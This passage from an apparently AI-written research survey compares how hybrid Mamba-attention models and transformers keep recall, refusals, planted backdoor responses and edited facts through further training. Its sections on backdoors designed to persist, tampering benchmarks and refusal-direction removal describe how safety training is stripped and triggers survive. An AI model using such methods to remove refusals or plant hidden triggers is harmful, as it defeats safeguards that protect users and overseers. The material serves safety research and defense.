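The repair, called QK-Restore, is a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues replaced the query and key matrices in the fine-tuned model's attention layers with those from before fine-tuning, and kept all the other fine-tuned weights. This requires no training, but it needs a saved copy of the earlier model. Like deleting the adapters from one component, it undoes only the changes fine-tuning made to that part of the model.

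Fine-tuning lowered HypeNet-2B's accuracy on numbers at 128,000 tokens from 88.0% to 48.4%. Restoring the query and key matrices together raised it to 83.2%, compared with 79.0% for queries alone and 71.6% for keys alone. Restoring the value matrices instead reduced accuracy further, to 36.6%. Changes to the queries and keys evidently caused much of the loss in this model.

The math skill seems to be stored mostly elsewhere. The repair lowered HypeNet-9B's GSM8K score by 3.0 points, after a gain of 47 points, and changed the smaller HypeNets' scores by less than half a point. The researchers could therefore undo much of the damage to recall and keep most of the new skill.

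The repair works less well at the longest distances. On numbers at 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B recovered only 10 of the 58 points it had lost, and Jet-Nemotron's score fell further, from 11.6% to 7.6%. Changes to other weights must account for part of the loss. Even when the researchers froze the query and key matrices throughout fine-tuning, HypeNet-2B fell from 88.0% to 76.4% on numbers at 128,000 tokens. The changed weights in the recurrent layers are a likely cause, since they control how fast the state fades and what the attention layers receive. Restoring those weights in the same way would test this.

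### Whether transformers lose recall too

The theorem concerns softmax attention and has no term for recurrence, so it should apply equally to a pure transformer. Any added risk in a hybrid would have to come from having few attention layers. If a transformer's matrices drift in some layers, others may still find the right token, but a hybrid has fewer attention layers that could compensate.

Zhou and colleagues ran a transformer control, but on different models and only up to 64,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed, going from 95.8% to 92.6% on numbers and from 98.6% to 99.4% on identifiers. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 99.6% to 90.8% on identifiers. Mistral-7B fell much further, from 90.2% to 59.6% on numbers and from 81.0% to 4.8% on identifiers. Restoring the queries and keys of its most important retrieval layers raised the identifier score only to 5.4%.

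At 64,000 tokens, a transformer had the largest loss in the study. HypeNet-9B lost about as much as Mistral on numbers but only 5 points on identifiers, and HypeNet-5B lost nothing on either. Having many attention layers therefore doesn't guarantee that recall survives. It may still help, because the training signal leveled off at long distances in Qwen2.5-3B but kept decaying in HypeNet-2B. But the theorem predicts exponential decay for both models, so this difference also suggests that its assumptions don't hold for at least one of them.

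A better control would take the transformer each HypeNet was converted from, fine-tune it on the same traces, and test both models at the same lengths. Converting that transformer several times with different numbers of attention layers would then show whether the loss grows as the number of attention layers falls.

Even a clear result would only be about recall, an ability these models had before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned behavior, such as a refusal or a writing style, might survive later training that destroys long-range recall. But if a model was fine-tuned to give a certain reply when a trigger phrase appears far back in the text, training on reasoning traces could leave it able to produce the reply but unable to recall the phrase.

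### Which changes to protect against in a state-space layer

Earlier work on recurrent layers examined which weight changes would leave an old skill intact. *Mamba-CL* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in image classifiers built on Mamba, which learned to recognize several groups of classes one after another without seeing the earlier groups again.

To keep an old task intact, the layer should produce the same output as before on that task's inputs. Let the rows of X be those inputs. In this section, δ stands for the step size that earlier formulas wrote as Δₜ, so that Δ can mark a change in a weight. W_δ, W_B and W_C are the matrices that compute the step size, the write vector B and the read vector C from the input. The conditions are

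X ΔW_δ = 0, X ΔW_C = 0, (δX) ΔW_B = 0 and δ ΔA = 0

The first condition keeps the step sizes the same on old inputs, the second preserves how the layer reads its state, the third preserves what the layer writes, and the fourth preserves the decay. If the old inputs have no component along some direction in the input space, the weights that read that direction can change freely. Because every step size is positive, the fourth condition holds exactly only if A stays fixed.

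These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary, since a change in the step size could cancel a change in A. They are also hard to meet exactly, because real inputs use almost every direction a little. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated the least-used directions as free and let through 5% to 10% of the part of each update that would otherwise be blocked, so that the model could still learn.

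Forgetting here is the drop from a model's best accuracy on each earlier group to its final accuracy, averaged over groups. With ten groups from ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings and other unusual images, protection reduced forgetting from 28.5 to 4.1 points. With ten groups from DomainNet, which mixes photos, sketches and paintings, it reduced forgetting from 64.7 to 3.5 points and raised final accuracy from 39.4% to 85.0%. Protecting A helped least and protecting the step size helped most, probably because the step size affects both the decay and the writing.

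Without a method to protect against forgetting, MambaVision, which combines Mamba with attention, forgot about as much (25.0 points on ImageNet-R) as two Mamba-based models without attention, Vim (23.5) and VMamba (25.9). Cheng and colleagues tested vision transformers only with other methods that protect against forgetting, so the results don't show whether an unprotected transformer would forget less.

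Applying the method to a refusal in a hybrid language model would require a set of inputs that represent the refusal. It would also require separate protection for the attention layers and MLPs, because the four conditions cover only the state-space layers. For any hybrid that loses a behavior, the conditions do suggest measuring how much the step sizes on the old prompts have changed.

### Planted responses after further training

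A planted response to a trigger is convenient for testing durability because the experimenter knows exactly what should happen and ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger. In *BadScan*, Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024) tested three ordinary kinds of planted response in VMamba. They took models with planted responses, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and compared accuracy with and without the trigger.

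For two of the three planted responses, the trigger now had little effect. Accuracy was 80.1% without it and 78.4% with it in one case, and 80.5% and 82.8% in the other. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that all three responses had disappeared, but in the third case the trigger still lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 67.8%. The same trigger lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in a model retrained from scratch, so the images alone probably don't explain the drop, and some effect of the planted response may have survived. A fourth response, which the researchers had built into the model's architecture, survived both fine-tuning and retraining from scratch, so retraining the weights is not a complete defense if someone has tampered with the model's code.

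This is a weak test of durability. The model had originally responded by choosing a particular wrong class, and the new task had different classes, so the old response could not appear in its original form. The researchers also did not give a vision transformer the same further training.

Later training can remove ordinary planted responses from transformers too. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a fixed reply in three transformer language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, and afterward on programming and math along with some clean examples from the original task.

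The table shows how often the trigger produced the reply after planting and after the first round of clean training.

| Model | Ordinary response, planted | Ordinary response, after clean training | Response designed to persist, planted | Response designed to persist, after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
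| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The second round left the ordinary responses below 30% of their initial rate in all three models, while those designed to persist still worked 99% to 100% of the time. The share that survived the first round ranged from none to 70% among these three transformers, and the way the response was planted made an even larger difference. The losses in VMamba are therefore not evidence that recurrent layers retain planted responses less well than transformers do. None of these rates comes from a relearning test, so even the response that fell to 0% might be easy to restore.

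Methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve unwanted behavior. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate of a planted response designed to persist fell to 67% when the second round of training contained no examples from the original task, but stayed at 100% when it included clean examples of that task. A developer who protects a hybrid model's old skills during later training might also preserve a planted response that nobody has noticed.

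### Safety training under further fine-tuning

Refusals matter more than planted replies, and they are easy to remove from transformers. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful responses without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%.

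In all 21 models, at least one method raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave similar results, so size alone seems to offer little protection. The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The defense that lowered the worst score most, by 0.12, also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18.

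Harmless training data can weaken refusals as well. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign examples made the models more harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on math, sentiment classification or code, and treats the change as forgetting. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, and a correction applied while the model runs brought it below 1%.

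None of the models in TamperBench is a hybrid, and no one seems to have published a test that applies the same tampering to a matched hybrid and transformer. We therefore can't tell from these results whether refusals in Qwen3.5 or Olmo Hybrid would last longer than those in a transformer. The results do show how much a model's training history can matter. Under malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned versions typically ended up more harmful than the base versions. A difference of this size between a hybrid and an unrelated transformer could easily come from their training data.

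The toolkit accepts any model on Hugging Face, so it should run on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, perhaps with some changes for the recurrent layers. Its worst-case score might not distinguish the two, because the strongest methods push almost every model's score close to the maximum. Fine-tuning both on the same benign examples and measuring refusals at several checkpoints would be more informative, because it would show whether refusals fade faster in one model before they disappear from both.

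## Whether refusal has the same internal form in every architecture

If recurrent layers represent refusal differently from attention layers, refusal might be easier to lose or harder to find in a hybrid. In transformers, researchers can weaken or strengthen refusal by changing the activations along a single direction. Recent experiments show that the same method also works in pure recurrent models and in the hybrid Zamba2.

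### The refusal direction

To find the refusal direction, researchers give a chat model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at one point in the network. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Let r̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The causal test removes the part of each activation x that lies along it:

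x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

The new activation has no component along r̂, because r̂·x′ = r̂·x − r̂·x = 0. Everything perpendicular to r̂ stays the same. If the model now answers requests it used to refuse, its refusals depended on this direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran this test on 13 open chat models, all transformers, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing one direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals in each model, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

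A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so the direction found by subtracting the averages could reflect recognizing harm, preparing to refuse, or both.

### Removing the direction from recurrent models

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, extended the test to models without attention. They estimated each model's own refusal direction, removed it, and gave the model plain harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe text, judged harmful.

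| Model | Type | Unmodified | Own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | pure recurrent | 10.5 | 41.5 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | pure recurrent | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | 2.5 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | transformer | 26.5 | 50.0 |

Refusals in the two Mamba models evidently depend on such a direction too, but the results show no clear advantage for either architecture. Removing the direction raised harmful responses by 48 points in Llama, 42 in Falcon3-Mamba, 31 in Falcon-Mamba and 23.5 in Mistral, so both recurrent models fell between the two transformers. The order is the same if we count only the requests that each model had not already answered harmfully. After removal, Llama answered 49% of these harmfully, Falcon3-Mamba 42%, Falcon-Mamba 35% and Mistral 32%.

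After refusal removal, the four models lie within 9 points of each other, which is less than two standard errors with 200 requests per model. The models also come from three developers and had different safety training, which could easily account for gaps of this size. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of open models and found no uniform rise in resistance to refusal removal. Its Qwen pairs changed from transformer to hybrid, but many other things changed between releases as well.

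### Rotating one model's activations onto another's

Two models can both have a refusal direction without representing refusal in the same way. To compare them, Bosco and Srinivasan gave a source model and a target model the same prompts. They then looked for the rotation R that best maps the source's activations Xₛ onto the target's activations Xₜ:

minimize ‖R Xₛ − Xₜ‖ subject to RᵀR = I

This is called an orthogonal Procrustes problem. The constraint prevents R from stretching or squeezing the space, so distances between prompts stay the same. A more flexible linear map could fit the target by reshaping the source's activations, so a good fit would be weaker evidence that the two models share a structure.

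The researchers rotated the refusal directions of Llama and Mistral into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, then removed each from Falcon-Mamba's activations. Harmful responses rose from 10.5% to 44.0% with Llama's direction and to 45.0% with Mistral's. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave a similar rate, 41.5%. As a control, they sent a random direction through a map between the same models and made the result perpendicular to Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction. Removing this control direction left harmful responses at 9.0% to 9.5%, so the increase doesn't come from disturbing the activations in just any way.

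Some rotation can carry any one direction onto any other, so Bosco and Srinivasan overstate the case when they argue that a rotation has no freedom to construct the target's refusal direction. They fitted the rotation R to a few hundred prompts, both harmful and harmless, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If both models separate the two groups, the best rotation will tend to line up the separations. The rotated directions were almost identical to Falcon-Mamba's own (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). Removing them was therefore nearly the same experiment as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and it had nearly the same result.

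A test on unfamiliar kinds of harm is more informative. The researchers fitted the rotation and the probes on seven of eight categories of harmful prompts and tested them on the eighth. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba averaged 0.95, as did a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. On discrimination, the hardest category, they scored 0.75 and 0.78 respectively. The two models therefore seem to arrange harmful prompts in similar ways, though some categories may be hard for any probe because their harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other.

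When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33. But if the mismatches paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it would fall even for models that agreed only on which prompts are harmful. Shuffling prompts separately within the harmful and harmless groups would test whether the models match in more detail.

With rotation, removal also worked only one way between the architectures. When a direction was rotated from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral, the judge rated 92.5% of responses harmful, but only 3% of the texts were coherent, so the researchers don't count the result as evidence. With a flexible map, directions from the Mamba models worked in both transformers.

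### The hybrid and RWKV-6

Zamba2-7B, the only hybrid in these removal experiments, consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers, with attention in 13 of its 81 layers. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated Llama's refusal direction into Zamba2 and removed it from the outputs of either the Mamba layers or the attention layers. They did the same in RWKV-6, a purely recurrent model of a different design. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

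| Model and place of removal | Unmodified | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 | 180 |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 180 |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 | 300 |

In Zamba2, the refusal direction had a far larger effect than the random control at the Mamba output. At the attention output, its effect was small, and the confidence interval (11.9% to 22.8%) slightly overlapped the control's (5.5% to 14.0%). Someone who examined only the attention layers could conclude that the model has no usable refusal direction.

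However, the researchers searched for a better removal strength only at the Mamba output, after the strength they had chosen for adding the direction broke the text. At the attention output, they kept the strength chosen for adding the direction, so a similar search there might have found a larger effect. The Mamba result also holds at a weaker setting where all the text stayed coherent, with 60.0% harmful responses for the refusal direction and 5.0% for the random one (60 requests each).

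Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the Mamba output matters more because Zamba2 has so many more Mamba layers. Relative to the size of the activations, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was similar in a typical Mamba layer (0.37) and a typical attention layer (0.28). The total was 24.9 over the 68 Mamba layers and 3.6 over the 13 attention layers. But the direction was removed from only a handful of the Mamba layers, so the total over all 68 can't directly explain the effect of removing it. Removing the direction from equal numbers of layers of each type, at several strengths, would be a fairer comparison.

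The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction also raised the share of harmful responses, to 32.3%. This model seems sensitive to almost any disturbance where the direction was removed. Human raters saw a clearer difference, judging 17 of 28 responses (60.7%) harmful after removal of the refusal direction and 1 of 17 (5.9%) after removal of the random one, but these samples are small. The samples they rated for Zamba2's attention output were also small, with 14 and 15 responses.

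These small numbers matter because the automatic judge has been checked mainly on Falcon-Mamba. On that model, the judge agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and its five errors all overstated the harm. Zamba2-7B and RWKV-6 are also single safety-trained models, so the results may not hold for other hybrids such as Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1.

### Estimating the direction at the write site

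A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and it depends on where in the network researchers measure them. Activations at a write site reflect what one layer has just computed, while those in the residual stream reflect everything that all earlier layers have added, so the difference there may include topic, tone and other properties unrelated to refusing.

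Bosco and Srinivasan found that attempts to strengthen refusal depend on where the refusal direction is estimated. They used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) that produced harmful responses about 98% of the time in Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. Adding a refusal direction estimated at the write site greatly reduced this rate. A direction estimated in the residual stream tended to garble the text before it produced refusals.

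Activations in the residual stream are also larger, by a factor of 7.8 in Falcon-Mamba and 27.9 in Mistral, so adding the direction at the same strength changes them proportionally less. To separate the possible causes, the researchers kept the absolute strength the same in each model and varied where they estimated the direction and where they added it. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses over 100 requests.

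| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| write site | write site | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| write site | residual stream | 6.0 | 23.0 |
| residual stream | residual stream | 100.0 | 48.0 |

The results depended heavily on where they estimated the direction and little on where they added it. The two places of addition tie exactly in Falcon-Mamba because each of its blocks adds only the Mamba output to the residual stream, so adding a vector just before or just after that step gives the same sum. Only the Mistral results really test whether the place of addition matters, and the 15% and 23% there have overlapping confidence intervals. At other strengths, the two places sometimes differed in Mistral. The 100% in Falcon-Mamba mostly represents broken text, which the judge counts as harmful.

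A second measurement helps explain why the residual stream is a poor place to estimate the refusal direction. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character, which moves the activations along a separate role-play direction. In Mistral's residual stream, the role-play direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the refusal direction, so strengthening one also strengthened the other. At the attention output, the similarity was −0.11, so the two were almost independent.

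The write-site rule has exceptions. A direction from Llama's residual stream, applied weakly, reduced harmful responses from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent, although this test used only 40 requests. Arditi and colleagues also took their directions from the residual stream, and these worked in all 13 transformers they tested. The safest conclusion is that write-site estimates work over a wider range of strengths. So in a hybrid, it makes sense to estimate the direction separately at the recurrent and attention outputs before concluding that refusal has disappeared.

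Write sites don't have to carry information between tokens. In both transformers, adding a direction estimated at the MLP output also restored refusals.

### Recognizing harm and producing a refusal

MLPs may be where safety training does much of its work. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. For each activation h, they computed the scores z that the model would give to possible next tokens if it stopped there, and compared typical openings of a refusal with typical openings of a compliant answer:

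E(h) = log Σ_refusal exp(z) − log Σ_comply exp(z)

The increase in E across an attention layer or MLP shows how much that component pushes the model toward refusing. The researchers subtracted the average increase on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

Probes could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and post-training did not consistently improve this. But in all 18 pairs, post-training made the MLPs push harder toward refusal on harmful prompts. If this holds in hybrids, much of trained refusal may be in a component they share with transformers. The MLPs can't be essential to refusal, though, because Falcon-Mamba has none.

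Recognizing harm also isn't enough for a model to refuse. In Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for programming with little safety training, Bosco and Srinivasan could identify harmful prompts almost perfectly from the activations, but adding the direction never produced refusals at any strength that left the text readable. In Falcon-Mamba, the step size Δₜ, which gates the recurrent state, also predicted whether a prompt was harmful (AUROC 0.95). But when they replaced Δₜ with a constant, the model still refused 23 of 24 requests, compared with 22 before, so its refusals don't seem to depend on that signal.

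Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, and vice versa, and measured how far E shifted. They then reset selected later MLPs to their original outputs. This blocked 64% to 87% of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, excluding one case with no clear shift to block, but only 19% and 11% in the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Refusal may depend less on those MLPs in the hybrid, perhaps because the recurrent layers carry part of the signal.

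But the copying barely changed the hybrid's behavior, so the MLPs had almost no change to block. Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 of 100 harmless prompts both before and after the copying, whereas Gemma's refusals rose from 14 to 58. The models also differ in training, so architecture may not be the cause of this difference.

### Using the direction as a defense

Bosco and Srinivasan also used the direction to protect models. A linear detector checks each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt, the system adds the refusal direction while the model writes its answer. Against the jailbreak described above, this lowered the rate of harmful responses from 98% to 5% in Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% in Mistral and from 25% to 0% in Llama. In Zamba2, adding the direction at the attention output lowered the rate from 31.7% to 0%, while adding it at the Mamba output lowered it to 5%. RWKV-6 improved less, from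 47.5% to 27.5%, in a test with only 40 requests.

A much simpler defense uses the same detector to trigger a fixed refusal message. In Falcon-Mamba, it stopped all the attacks in the comparison, as did adding the direction to the activations. On harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, the model refused 47.5% with the fixed message and 46.3% with the added direction, compared with 32.5% without a defense. The detector accounts for nearly all of the protection, and changing the activations added no measurable benefit.

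The fixed message is also more reliable for long answers. The researchers had limited responses to 64 tokens. When they allowed 256, the share of Falcon-Mamba's responses that were harmful rose from 5% to 17.5%, and only about a tenth of the answers remained coherent. No strength they tried both blocked the attacks and kept the answers coherent.

A detector trained on Zamba2's Mamba output flagged every harmless prompt that was wrapped in jailbreak wording, even after the researchers added such prompts to its training data. The same addition fixed the problem for a detector trained on the attention output. The attention output is therefore the better place to detect harm in this hybrid, although removing refusal works better at the Mamba output.

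A direction mapped from another model may be most useful when the new model has few labeled examples. With 64 labeled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, a detector based on Llama's direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category, while one built from those labels alone caught 62.8%. Both wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts came from familiar categories, and the researchers did not test this on a hybrid.

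## Editing facts and unlearning data

A model that loses its refusal direction starts answering questions it used to refuse, so its weights must already have contained the knowledge behind those answers. To correct or remove that knowledge, a developer can edit a single fact or train the model to unlearn a body of data. Researchers developed both kinds of technique on transformers, and many of these methods target the MLPs, which a pure Mamba model doesn't have.

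### Locating a fact

Causal tracing looks for the activations a model needs to recall a fact. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to Mamba-2.8B and to Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size. Both models learned from about 300 billion tokens of the same dataset, the Pile, so they are fairly well matched. The method runs a model three times:

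1. In the clean run, the prompt is "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the model gives the correct answer, "basketball", a probability p. The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace Michael Jordan with Pelé. The probability of "basketball" falls to p*.
3. In the patched run, they keep Pelé in the prompt but put one saved activation h back in its place. The probability of "basketball" is now p*(h).

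The indirect effect of the activation is

IE(h) = (p*(h) − p*) / (p − p*)

If p = 0.80, p* = 0.05 and patching an activation raises the answer's probability to 0.50, the activation's effect is 0.6. An effect of 1 would mean that the patch restored the probability to 0.80.

Across 400 facts, patching Mamba's residual stream had strong effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models. The shift was abrupt in Mamba, at around layer 46, and less sharp in Pythia. The model seems to collect information about the subject once it has processed the full name, and to move the relevant part to the end of the prompt in later layers.

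The two models differed in which parts did this work. A Mamba block computes

o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

where s is the output of the state-space path, which carries information from earlier tokens, and g is a gate computed from the current token alone. The symbol ⊗ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and W_o projects the result into the residual stream. Two other matrices, W_a and W_g, feed the state-space path and the gate.

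In Pythia, the MLP outputs had strong effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of the Mamba block was specialized in this way. The state-space output s mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, much like attention in a transformer. The gate had only a weak effect at the subject, and the full output o mattered at both positions.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that W_o is central to recall. Blocking o did the most damage, but we would expect that because it also blocks s and g. They tried to isolate W_o by subtracting the effects of s and g from the effect of o, and a large effect remained at the subject. However, o depends on the product of s and g, so restoring both can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. The remaining effect could come from this interaction rather than from W_o.

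### Changing a fact with a rank-one edit

Editing gives more direct evidence about W_o. The method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns the value Wk when it receives the key k. To make a model answer that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, the editor

1. runs the prompt and records the vector k* that enters W at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron",
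2. searches for an output v* that makes "England" the likely answer while leaving answers about other people, such as Joe Biden, as they were, and
3. changes W so that k* produces v*.

The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, and any key perpendicular to k* gives the same output as before. The added matrix is a column times a row, so its rank is one. ROME's formula also accounts for which keys are common, so that the edit disturbs them less. If k* has length 1, the simple version is the same calculation as a full overwrite in Gated DeltaNet (βₜ = 1, no decay), but ROME edits a weight matrix instead of the recurrent state.

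Sharma and colleagues made 2,000 such edits at each layer they tested, separately for W_a, W_g and W_o. They scored each set of edits by the harmonic mean of three rates: how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, how often this also held for paraphrases, and how often facts about similar subjects stayed correct. A single low rate lowers the harmonic mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, so rates of 100%, 100% and 50% give 75% rather than 83%.

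Edits to any of the three matrices could score well in a range of early and middle layers. Editing W_o gave the best results overall, which supports the tracing result. Edits to W_o and W_g worked less well after about layer 43, near the point where recall shifts to the end of the prompt. Edits to W_a in early layers carried over poorly to paraphrases, and edits to W_g failed suddenly at some middle layers. The researchers compare W_o to the matrix that ROME edits in a transformer's MLP, which can also be edited successfully over a range of layers.

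The success criterion is lenient, because "England" only has to be more probable than "France", and a third answer might still be more probable than both. The experiment also didn't include further training of the edited models, so we don't know whether an edited fact survives later training better in Mamba than in Pythia.

Edits can also damage transformers and recurrent models in similar ways. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used MEMIT, a related method that edits several layers. In both Llama 3 8B and Mamba-2.8B, the further the new fact was from the old one, the more the edit distorted the model's internal representations.

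### Blocking information between tokens

Causal tracing shows where a fact matters but not how it travels. In a transformer, researchers can set the attention weight between two tokens to zero and see whether the answer suffers, a method known as attention knockout. Mamba has no attention weights, but its recurrence gives an equivalent. In one channel, token i contributes

Cₜ exp(Δₜ A) … exp(Δᵢ₊₁ A) Δᵢ Bᵢ xᵢ

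to the output at a later token t. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set this contribution to zero for chosen pairs of tokens, in nine consecutive layers at a time. They used 672 facts that all the main models recalled correctly, and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. The relation words in the table are the part of the prompt that specifies the question, such as "is owned by".

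| Source blocked from the last token | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | large drop in later middle layers | large drop in later middle layers | large drop in later middle layers |
| Relation words | matters most in early layers | matters in later layers | matters in later layers |
| First token of the prompt | clear drop | little effect | little effect |
| Last token itself | little effect | drop, then a sharp rise, in late layers | little effect |

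Falcon-Mamba resembled Mamba-1, the original Mamba design. Llama 3 and Mistral followed the transformer pattern. All the models relied on information flowing directly from the subject to the end of the prompt, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 differed in how much they relied on the last token. Therefore, a finding about one kind of recurrent layer may not hold for another.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's contribution to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They do not explain this strange result. The test contained only facts the model already got right, so any change that raised the probability of its first choice would look like better recall. Repeating the test on facts the model gets wrong would show whether this explains the rise.

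Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of cut works. A Mamba layer applies a short convolution before the recurrence, which mixes each token with the three before it. Sharma and colleagues found that the model could often still use a token after they cut its direct contribution, so they blocked the token from reaching any later token instead. Endy and colleagues report that cutting only the direct contribution reproduces the patterns known from transformers. The convolution carries information only three tokens ahead, so this simpler cut can still reveal the main routes, but it probably understates how much the model depends on them.

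Endy and colleagues then sorted the channels by how fast they decay. Blocking information from the subject in only the slowest third of channels had almost the same effect as blocking it in all of them, and blocking it in the fastest third had little effect. If the same is true in hybrids, factual recall may be especially sensitive to later training that speeds up decay.

### What separate MLPs might change

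A pure Mamba model has to store its facts in the projections and inner parameters of its recurrent layers, because it has few other weights. Hybrids usually have MLPs as well. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes models that alternate Mamba-2 layers with MLPs and use attention in about 8% of layers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues put an MLP after every recurrent and attention layer in their hybrid, as Qwen does in Qwen3.5.

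A hybrid model might store facts in its MLPs, as transformers seem to do, and use its recurrent layers mostly to move them, or it might store some facts in each. In the first case, changing the recurrent output projection, as the Mamba results suggest, would edit the wrong part of the model. Causal tracing on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid could help show where the facts are stored if it restored the MLP, recurrent and attention outputs separately. Researchers should then test edits directly, because tracing doesn't always identify the layers where editing works best.

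### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Training then minimizes

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss falls as the model gets better on the retain set. The weight λ balances the two losses. If λ is too small, the model loses unrelated abilities, and if λ is too large, the model keeps the unwanted ones.

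Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget examples as rejected replies, as in DPO but with no preferred reply to go with them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations at a chosen layer instead. It picks a random direction u and a length c before training, and uses the forget loss

L_forget = average over forget texts of Σₜ ‖h(t) − c u‖²

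where h(t) is the activation at token t. On forbidden topics, the later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector at every token. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text close to their original values.

RMU can stop a model from revealing a fact in response to one kind of question but not another. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used it to remove 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from the transformer Llama-3.2-3B. The share of facts the model revealed in response to direct questions fell from 92% to 8%. When they also asked indirect questions that never named the disaster, the model revealed 68% of the facts across both kinds of question. When they gave the model each fact and asked which event it belonged to, it still answered correctly for 96%. Their method, JensUn++, which trains the model to decline such questions,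 reduced all of these rates to zero.

RMU computes its loss on the residual stream, so it can also be applied to a pure Mamba model, which has no MLPs. Training would then have to change Mamba's own weights. An MLP processes one token at a time, while a change to Mamba's input projection also alters what the layer writes into its state. In both pure Mamba and hybrid models, scrambled activations from a forbidden passage would enter the states of later layers and might disturb the answer to a harmless question that follows. A transformer stores scrambled entries too, but its attention can give them little weight. This concern is untested, but a simple check would be to put a passage from the forget set before ordinary questions and see whether accuracy falls more in a hybrid than in a transformer.

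### Abilities that return after brief retraining

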